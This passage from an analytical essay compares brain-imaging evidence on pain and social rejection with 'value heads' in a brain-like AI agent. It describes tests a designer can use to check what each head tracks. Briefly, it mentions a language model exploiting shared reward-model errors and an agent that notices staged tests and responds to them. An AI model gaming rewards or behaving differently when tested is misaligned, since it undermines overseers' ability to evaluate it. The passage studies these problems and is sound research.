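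Pain and rejection could still share a quantity alongside their specific ones. In the four-voxel example, pain raises every voxel by 2 and adds (1, 1, −1, −1), while rejection raises every voxel by 2 and adds (1, −1, 1, −1). The shared increase of 2 doesn't affect the output of either specific pattern. A third pattern, with a weight of 1 on every voxel, would give 8 for either state, and an observer might reasonably call that output "unpleasantness".

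The training method also favoured patterns that leave out whatever the conditions share. Woo and colleagues trained the pain pattern to distinguish painful heat from all three other conditions, including the ex-partner's photograph, and the rejection pattern to distinguish the photograph from painful heat. They did this to find patterns specific to each state, if any existed. Their results show that specific patterns exist, but can't show that the brain has no pattern common to both.

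Woo and colleagues also looked for common patterns by training new ones in small areas throughout the brain, this time comparing only heat with warmth or ex-partner with friend. In several places, including the striatum, the posterior cingulate cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, patterns trained on one state also detected the other. They link these places to memory, motivation and thinking about other people rather than to pain itself. Patterns in the main pain-processing regions could detect the state they were trained on, but not the other.

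In one part of the anterior cingulate, the pain pattern was 85% accurate for pain and the rejection pattern was 71% accurate for rejection, but each scored about 50%, or chance, on the other state. The researchers had selected that part because patterns there didn't transfer between the two states, so the chance scores are weaker evidence than they look. In a separate analysis that avoids this problem, they compared the pain and rejection patterns in regions that both states activated and found no significant correlation.

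In this paper, Kross, Wager and their coauthors withdraw the team's earlier interpretation of the overlap. They attribute the change to the finer analysis, not to the 20 additional people. They also note that fMRI blurs together the activity of many neurons. Different patterns therefore imply different neural activity, but the neurons may be doing different things even when the patterns are similar.

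### Common and specific patterns together

In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022) gave 55 healthy people mechanical pain, painful heat, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four intensities. Participants rated everything on the same scale. The researchers then used a single regression method to estimate both a common pattern of brain activity, which tracked unpleasantness across all the stimuli, and patterns specific to each type.

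The specific patterns were largely in early sensory pathways. The common pattern extended across midline regions, the forebrain, the insula and somatosensory areas. Predicting how bad people felt required both kinds of pattern. The patterns also predicted unpleasantness in new groups of people. Čeko and colleagues report that the patterns tracked unpleasantness rather than general arousal or salience.

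These results resemble the combined account of the rat experiments, in which a general channel for good and bad exists alongside more specific predictions. A common pattern also fits Byrnes's design, since an agent that adds its value heads into a total V has to represent that total somewhere. But Čeko and colleagues didn't include social rejection, so their results can't show how much of its unpleasantness belongs to the common pattern.

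### The case for a shared system

Supporters of a shared system also rely on evidence from outside brain imaging. In *Broken Hearts and Broken Bones*, Eisenberger (2012) argues that physical and social pain both depend on mu-opioid signalling, the system through which morphine relieves pain, and notes that people describe rejection in words for physical pain. *The optimal calibration hypothesis* argues that early social animals already had an alarm for injury, and that using it for social threats too would have been more efficient than evolving a second one.

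Woo and colleagues accept the chemical evidence but suggest that opioids may regulate the response to any stressful event, and that a painkiller that also eases rejection may act on general pathways for unpleasant feelings. Similarly, in an agent with value heads, halving the drive weights on pain and disapproval would make both less aversive even if the two heads had nothing in common.

The two sides disagree about whether the distress of pain and the distress of rejection are the same in the regions that process pain. Their positions are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since proponents of the shared theory never claimed that the two systems were identical, and Woo and colleagues don't claim that nothing is shared. In *Social Pain and the Brain* (2014), Eisenberger reviewed the controversy two months before Woo and colleagues published their patterns, and so couldn't respond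 to their cross-tests.

Both sides also accept that one state can affect the other. The review *The influence of social signals on the self-experience of pain* describes three imaging studies in which healthy people rated painful stimuli as more intense after other players had excluded them from the ball-tossing game. An accurate pain head would then have to respond to exclusion, as in the case of hunger and injury in animals.

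### Later tests

Eisenberger and colleagues first reported an overlap between physical pain and social rejection in the dorsal anterior cingulate. A later meta-analysis of rejection studies, cited in *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, confirmed activity in the anterior insula but not in the dorsal anterior cingulate.

The separation between the patterns is also less complete than it first appeared. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared the brain activity of 165 people in pain with several existing patterns. The average correlation was 0.074 with the pain pattern and 0.017 with a rejection pattern. The second correlation was much smaller but, with so many people, still clearly above zero. The rejection pattern's 59% on heat pain may therefore have reflected a weak response that a study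 of 59 people was too small to confirm.

A pattern can also pass one test of whether it is specific to the experience it's named for and fail another. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained a pattern on reactions to unpleasant images and found that it didn't respond to physical pain. This supports the idea that the two have separate patterns. But Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, applied Wager's pain pattern to people looking at images of others in pain, and it could distinguish those images from painless ones even though the viewers weren't in physical pain. Testing the pattern only on rejection would not have revealed this response.

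The related dispute about seeing someone else in pain was still open in 2025. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes the same two objections to overlapping activity: it may reflect arousal or general negative feeling, or it may hide distinct patterns within one region. In *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2025) trained brain-activity patterns on data from people watching others suffer exclusion or separation. Because those people were feeling empathy, the results are only indirect evidence about a person's own rejection.

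### From trained patterns to value heads

A pain head forecasts future pain, so it should respond when a warning cue appears. Wager's imaging pattern responded strongly to painful heat but hardly at all while people waited for it. The pattern is therefore closer to a measurement of the innate signal r_i than of the forecast V_i, and separate innate signals don't guarantee separate forecasts.

Timing may also have exaggerated the difference between pain and rejection. Participants felt the heat on their arm during the scan, while the rejection had happened weeks or months earlier. Wager's pattern responded little when people recalled pain they had felt seconds before, so it could have responded little to an ex-partner's photograph partly because the rejection was a memory. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that their stimuli refer to the past and suggest using the ball-tossing game as an additional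 test.

The experimenters also kept pain and rejection apart by presenting them on separate trials. If they had shown the ex-partner's photograph during every painful stimulus and the friend's during every warm one, the "pain" and "rejection" trials would have been identical, and so would the trained patterns. A value head must learn from whatever the agent experiences, without an experimenter to separate its cues. The imaging studies therefore show that named predictors can be told apart after suitable training, but not that ordinary life provides such training.

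The pain label remained ambiguous despite careful training. According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, people's ratings of a pain's intensity and unpleasantness typically have a correlation above 0.9, and the studies behind Wager's pattern didn't separate the two, so the pattern could be tracking either or a mixture. The rejection label is also broad. When Woo's participants described their thoughts about the ex-partner, 40% of their negative emotion words expressed sadness, 23% anger and 10% pain.

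Researchers can decode a difference between brain patterns without showing that the brain uses it. They fitted the weights from outside the brain, so these patterns resemble value heads that only monitor an agent. In Wager's fourth study, with 21 people, the opioid remifentanil reduced the pain pattern's response by 53%. This is good evidence that the pattern tracks pain, but the drug also affects much else in the brain. An experimenter would have to change the pattern's activity alone and see whether people chose differently to show that it influences decisions.

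None of these experiments compared pain or rejection with hunger. An experimenter can switch from heat to a photograph within a minute, but hunger develops over hours, so people can't alternate between hungry and full trials in one session. For a cross-test, researchers would probably need to scan the same people on several days, fed on some and fasting on others, and apply painful heat on both kinds of day.

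## Tests that could show a label to be wrong

Brain researchers have to use scans and ratings to infer what a person expects, but the designer of an artificial agent can read every head's forecast directly, control what the agent experiences, and retrain a head as often as necessary. The designer can therefore test a label by presenting each cue alone, delivering a signal at random, retraining the heads, or calculating which forecasts are consistent with the data.

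### Presenting each cue alone

The simplest test is to make one cue occur without the others that usually accompany it and compare each head's forecast with the signal that follows. For example, the agent might injure itself while nobody is around to scold it. The designer records every head's output when the cue appears, then adds up the discounted amount of each signal over the following steps. Learning has to be off during the test, because otherwise the heads would learn the distinctions being tested from the test episodes. The agent's policy also has to stay the same, since the forecasts are based on it.

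Suppose injuries and scoldings have always coincided in an agent's life, while missed meals have varied independently. An injury produces pain of 1, a scolding produces disapproval of 1, and a missed meal produces hunger of 1 and a headache with pain of 0.3. If the heads' weights started at zero, the results would be:

| Cue presented alone | Pain forecast | Pain received | Disapproval forecast | Disapproval received | Hunger forecast | Hunger received |
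|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scolding | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed meal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A head's forecast counts against its label if it differs from the average signal received by more than noise can explain. Here the pain and disapproval heads both fail this test on injuries and scoldings. The pain head's response to a missed meal doesn't count against its label, because pain does follow.

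Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed these failures, and a model that has them can even score higher. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated classifier that is given a shape and a colour. The shape alone gives the right answer about 85% of the time. The classifier's training accuracy approached 99% when the colour agreed with the right answer in 98% of training examples. Its accuracy fell to 14% on test examples where the colour agreed only 2% of the time. A classifier that used only the shape stayed near 85% on both.

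The designer can get the heads' forecasts without staging any episodes, by giving the heads each cue as a hypothetical thought. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of test a "contrastive evaluation", in which researchers change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes unexpectedly. In one of the paper's tests, a language model rates how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The researchers know in advance that the ratings should be equal, but a designer may not know how much pain a scolding brings, so some of the episodes still have to happen.

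Chistiakov and Yanovich suggest checking, as a control, whether an ordinary learner with the same information could produce the same result. For value heads, the designer could check whether the disapproval head, after rescaling, predicts pain as well as the pain head does. If it does, the test episodes haven't separated the two signals, and the pain head's accuracy isn't evidence that its label is right.

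A pass applies only to the cues in the table, at the strengths the designer tried. The test also may not reveal causes. If the designer only waits for scoldings that occur without an injury, the hidden illness described earlier could still accompany them. Pain would then follow, and the pain head would pass even if the scoldings hadn't caused the pain.

### Delivering a signal at random

The designer can test whether scolding causes pain or only accompanies it by randomly choosing, in each period, whether someone scolds the agent. Random choice removes every link between the scolding and its usual causes, including causes nobody has thought of, so the difference in average pain between periods with and without scolding estimates the effect of scolding on pain.

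In the illness example, the pain head forecasts 0.67 more pain after a scolding, but scoldings given at random would make no difference to pain on average. With 64 periods, half with a scolding, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the designer could tell 0 from 0.67. Finding no difference would count against the label only as a guide to what happens when someone changes the cue.

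The designer of an artificial agent can also leave the scolding in place and block only the disapproval signal at random. If pain falls when the signal is blocked, disapproval itself was causing some of the pain, perhaps because the agent rushes away after a rebuke and trips. (Devaluation is different, because it changes how much an animal wants an outcome and not whether the outcome arrives.)

Delivering scoldings at random measures only their average effect. If scolding adds 0.2 to pain on busy days and removes 0.2 on quiet ones, the average could be zero even though scolding changes pain on both. Random scoldings are also undeserved, and the agent may react to them differently than to deserved ones.

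The illness is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which relying on the wrong cue improves predictions on ordinary data. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. An "underspecified" failure occurs when several predictors do equally well on ordinary data and training produces one of them arbitrarily. Random delivery can expose both kinds of failure, but retraining can expose only underspecified ones.

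### Retraining the heads

To test for underspecification, the designer trains the pain head several times on the same recorded experience, changing only the starting weights. After confirming that the versions are equally accurate on ordinary days, the designer gives them hypothetical thoughts in which cues that usually occur together appear separately. If the versions' forecasts differ, the agent's experience didn't determine what the pain head responds to. The test doesn't require inflicting pain, because it only compares forecasts.

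D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs weren't reliably the best on pixelated ones.

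Their study of genetic risk scores is closer to the problem of collinear cues, because many genetic variants almost always occur together. The researchers grouped such variants into clusters and built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. The predictors were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more for people the study classed as non-British. A predictor's accuracy in one group was only weakly related to its accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

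Retraining also changed how much language models relied on gender. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of a model and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but in the doctor test, the correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

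The designer also has to decide how much of the network to retrain. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five separately pretrained networks five times each, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more and tended to share mistakes, which suggests retraining the shared trunk as well as the heads. Retraining only the heads can still be informative, since *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads that shared a partly trained network but differed substantially in how strongly they preferred one answer to another.

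### Why retrained heads can agree and still be wrong

Agreement between heads is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the heads may share the same learning bias. In the first test's example, ten linear pain heads that started at zero would all wrongly forecast 0.5 for a scolding alone. Small random starting weights hardly help. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the final forecasts for a scolding have a standard deviation of only 0.007.

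Neural networks also have a "simplicity bias", a tendency to learn whichever cue is easiest to use, so retrained heads may all learn the same cue. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this bias has no known general solution. A hidden common cause also makes heads agree, as in the illness example, where every head learns the same weight of 0.67. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe retraining as a "conservative indicator" of what the data leave undetermined.

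Eisenstein and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a language model to maximize the average score from five reward models with different pretraining. The share of its answers that contained lists rose to about half, compared with only about 8% in the human preference data. Averaging didn't prevent this because the reward models shared the error. They suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way once answers differ enough from the training data.

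One remedy is to train the heads to differ, as *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) does with whole models. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) put several heads on a shared trunk and require all of them to fit the labelled training data. They also penalise any statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on unlabelled examples in which the cues don't occur together. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because a head could rely on the same cue as another and always give the opposite answer on those examples.

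The researchers tested the method on photographs in which, during training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. The score was the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary pair of models scored 34.8%. The diverse pair scored 82.4% after the researchers used a few labelled examples to choose the better head. Choosing between the ordinary models in the same way gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from the diversity rather than the choice.

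This method might produce one pain head that relies on injuries and another that relies on scoldings. The designer could then stage the episodes on which the two heads disagree most. Lee and colleagues built the method for classification, so a designer would have to adapt it to predict amounts.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the results depend heavily on how the cues are correlated in the unlabelled examples. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the cues were uncorrelated, and a rival method worked best when they were inversely correlated. Using the wrong kind of unlabelled examples lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. If the cues also coincide in the unlabelled examples, neither method can do better than chance.

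Replacing the best network design or pretraining with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and using more than two heads didn't meaningfully improve it. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of heads can disagree as much as required without any of them doing better than guessing. Deliberate diversity therefore makes a false pass less likely but can't rule one out.

### The range of forecasts that the data permit

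With linear heads, the designer can calculate the lowest and highest forecasts that any head could give while still fitting the data, rather than rely on a sample of trained heads. When injuries and scoldings always coincide, the pain head's two weights only have to add up to 1. If neither cue can relieve pain, neither weight can be negative, so the weight on scolding can be anything from 0 to 1.

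| Plan | Lowest pain forecast | Highest pain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and scolding at full strength | 1 | 1 |
| Injury at full strength, scolding at half strength | 0.5 | 1 |
| Injury alone | 0 | 1 |
| Scolding alone | 0 | 1 |

To find the range of possible forecasts for a plan with cue vector φ, the designer minimises and then maximises w·φ over all weights w that satisfy A w = b and any other known limits. Econometricians call this partial identification. The range depends heavily on these limits. If weights can be negative, the forecast for a scolding alone is unbounded. If the designer knows that a scolding adds between 0 and 0.2 to pain, the range for an injury alone shrinks to between 0.8 and 1.

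When cues only nearly coincide, several weightings fit the data almost equally well. Lee and colleagues define a near-optimal set that contains every predictor whose error stays below a chosen threshold. For two linear cues measured in standard deviations, suppose the designer accepts a mean squared error up to ε above the minimum. The weight on scolding can then differ from its best-fitting value by up to

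√(ε / (1 − ρ²))

With noise of variance 1, accepting a fit half a per cent worse (ε = 0.005) lets the weight move in either direction by up to 0.07 when the cues are uncorrelated, 0.16 when their correlation is 0.9, and 0.50 when it is 0.99.

A wide range is a reason to doubt any confident reading of the label. In the table's example, the data allow scoldings to add anything from 0 to 1 to the pain forecast, so an observer who says they add nothing has picked one end of that range. If the range had been 0.3 to 0.6, that claim would have been inconsistent with the data. The disapproval forecast for a scolding alone can also be anywhere from 0 to 1, so with drive weights of −1 for pain and −3 for disapproval, the total value could be anything from −4 to 0. The data therefore don't determine whether the agent would accept a scolding to avoid an action valued at −1.5.

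The calculation can't locate the true forecast within the range or reveal hidden causes, and the range is only as reliable as the designer's assumptions. For neural networks, nobody can check every predictor that fits the data. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on a simple task with two cues, and together the heads covered the solutions that the data allowed. In a larger network, the disagreement among diverse heads would give only a minimum width for the range.

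### How many separating episodes are enough

The earlier formula for variance inflation also gives the number of episodes needed to estimate a weight. For two cues measured in standard deviations, it is

n = σ² / [s² (1 − ρ²)]

where s is the target standard error and σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ = 1 and s = 0.05, this becomes 400 / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the cues coincide in most episodes and vary independently in the rest, with the same average and spread in both. If they coincide in 95% of episodes, their correlation is 0.95, and the designer needs about 4,100 episodes:

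| Share of episodes in which the cues vary independently | Correlation | Episodes needed | Of which the cues vary independently in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.9 | about 2,100 | about 210 |
| 5% | 0.95 | about 4,100 | about 205 |
| 1% | 0.99 | about 20,000 | about 200 |
| 0% | 1 | no number is enough | none |

The total rises steeply, but the last column stays close to 200 once coincidence is common, because the ordinary episodes already determine the sum of the two weights and the others only have to determine the difference. If each cue is present half the time, about half of these 200 episodes will have both cues or neither by chance, leaving about 100 that have one cue without the other. If there is already plenty of ordinary experience, a designer who can stage these separating episodes directly doesn't have to wait for 20,000 ordinary ones.

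Choosing between two candidate heads takes far fewer episodes. Suppose one forecasts pain of 0 for a scolding alone, the other forecasts 1, and one of them is right. With the same noise, the average pain across 16 staged scoldings would identify the right head about 98% of the time. Lee and colleagues similarly report that their method did better with four labelled examples than two other methods with 128.

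These numbers apply if the designer finds the best-fitting weights. A neural network may need more. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls cases where the companion cue points to the wrong answer "bias-conflicting examples", and notes that a learner can use them to avoid relying on that cue. But *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that existing methods still struggle when the training data contain very few such cases.

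### Practical limits

Staging a hundred injuries may be impractical, and inflicting severe pain to check a label may be wrong. It is often easier to withhold a cue that usually accompanies the injury. If people sometimes don't scold the agent when it injures itself, the designer can measure the pain from injury alone without causing extra injuries. Subtracting this from the pain when the agent is both injured and scolded gives the scolding's contribution, provided the two effects are additive.

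Making every pair of cues uncorrelated doesn't show that their effects add together. Suppose an agent has equal numbers of days with only an injury, only a scolding, only a missed meal, and all three. No two cues are then correlated. Pain of 1 follows every injury, so the pain head puts all its weight on injury. But hunger might reduce the pain of an injury to 0.6 while a scolding increases it by 0.4, so that the two effects cancel on days with all three. If the agent is injured and hungry but nobody scolds it, the head will forecast 1 and the agent will feel 0.6. Ten cues form only 45 pairs but 1,024 combinations, so the designer has to choose to test the combinations that matter most for the agent's plans.

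An agent with a good model of the world could also notice that a trial is staged, for example because a scolding has no cause or because injuries happen only when someone is taking notes. Its heads might then respond to the signs of a test as well as to the cue. Spreading the trials through the agent's ordinary life makes this less likely, but the agent's behaviour and surroundings then vary more, so the designer needs more trials.

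The results also go out of date when the agent learns new cues or changes its behaviour. Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to keep forming new concepts, and any of them can become a cue. If the agent gets a phone that usually rings before a scolding, the disapproval head may come to rely on the ringing, which wasn't in the original table. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models' rankings of summaries agreed less as a language model trained to score highly on one of them changed what it wrote. The designer therefore has to repeat the tests when the agent's behaviour changes, and add each important new cue to them before it always occurs with an old one.
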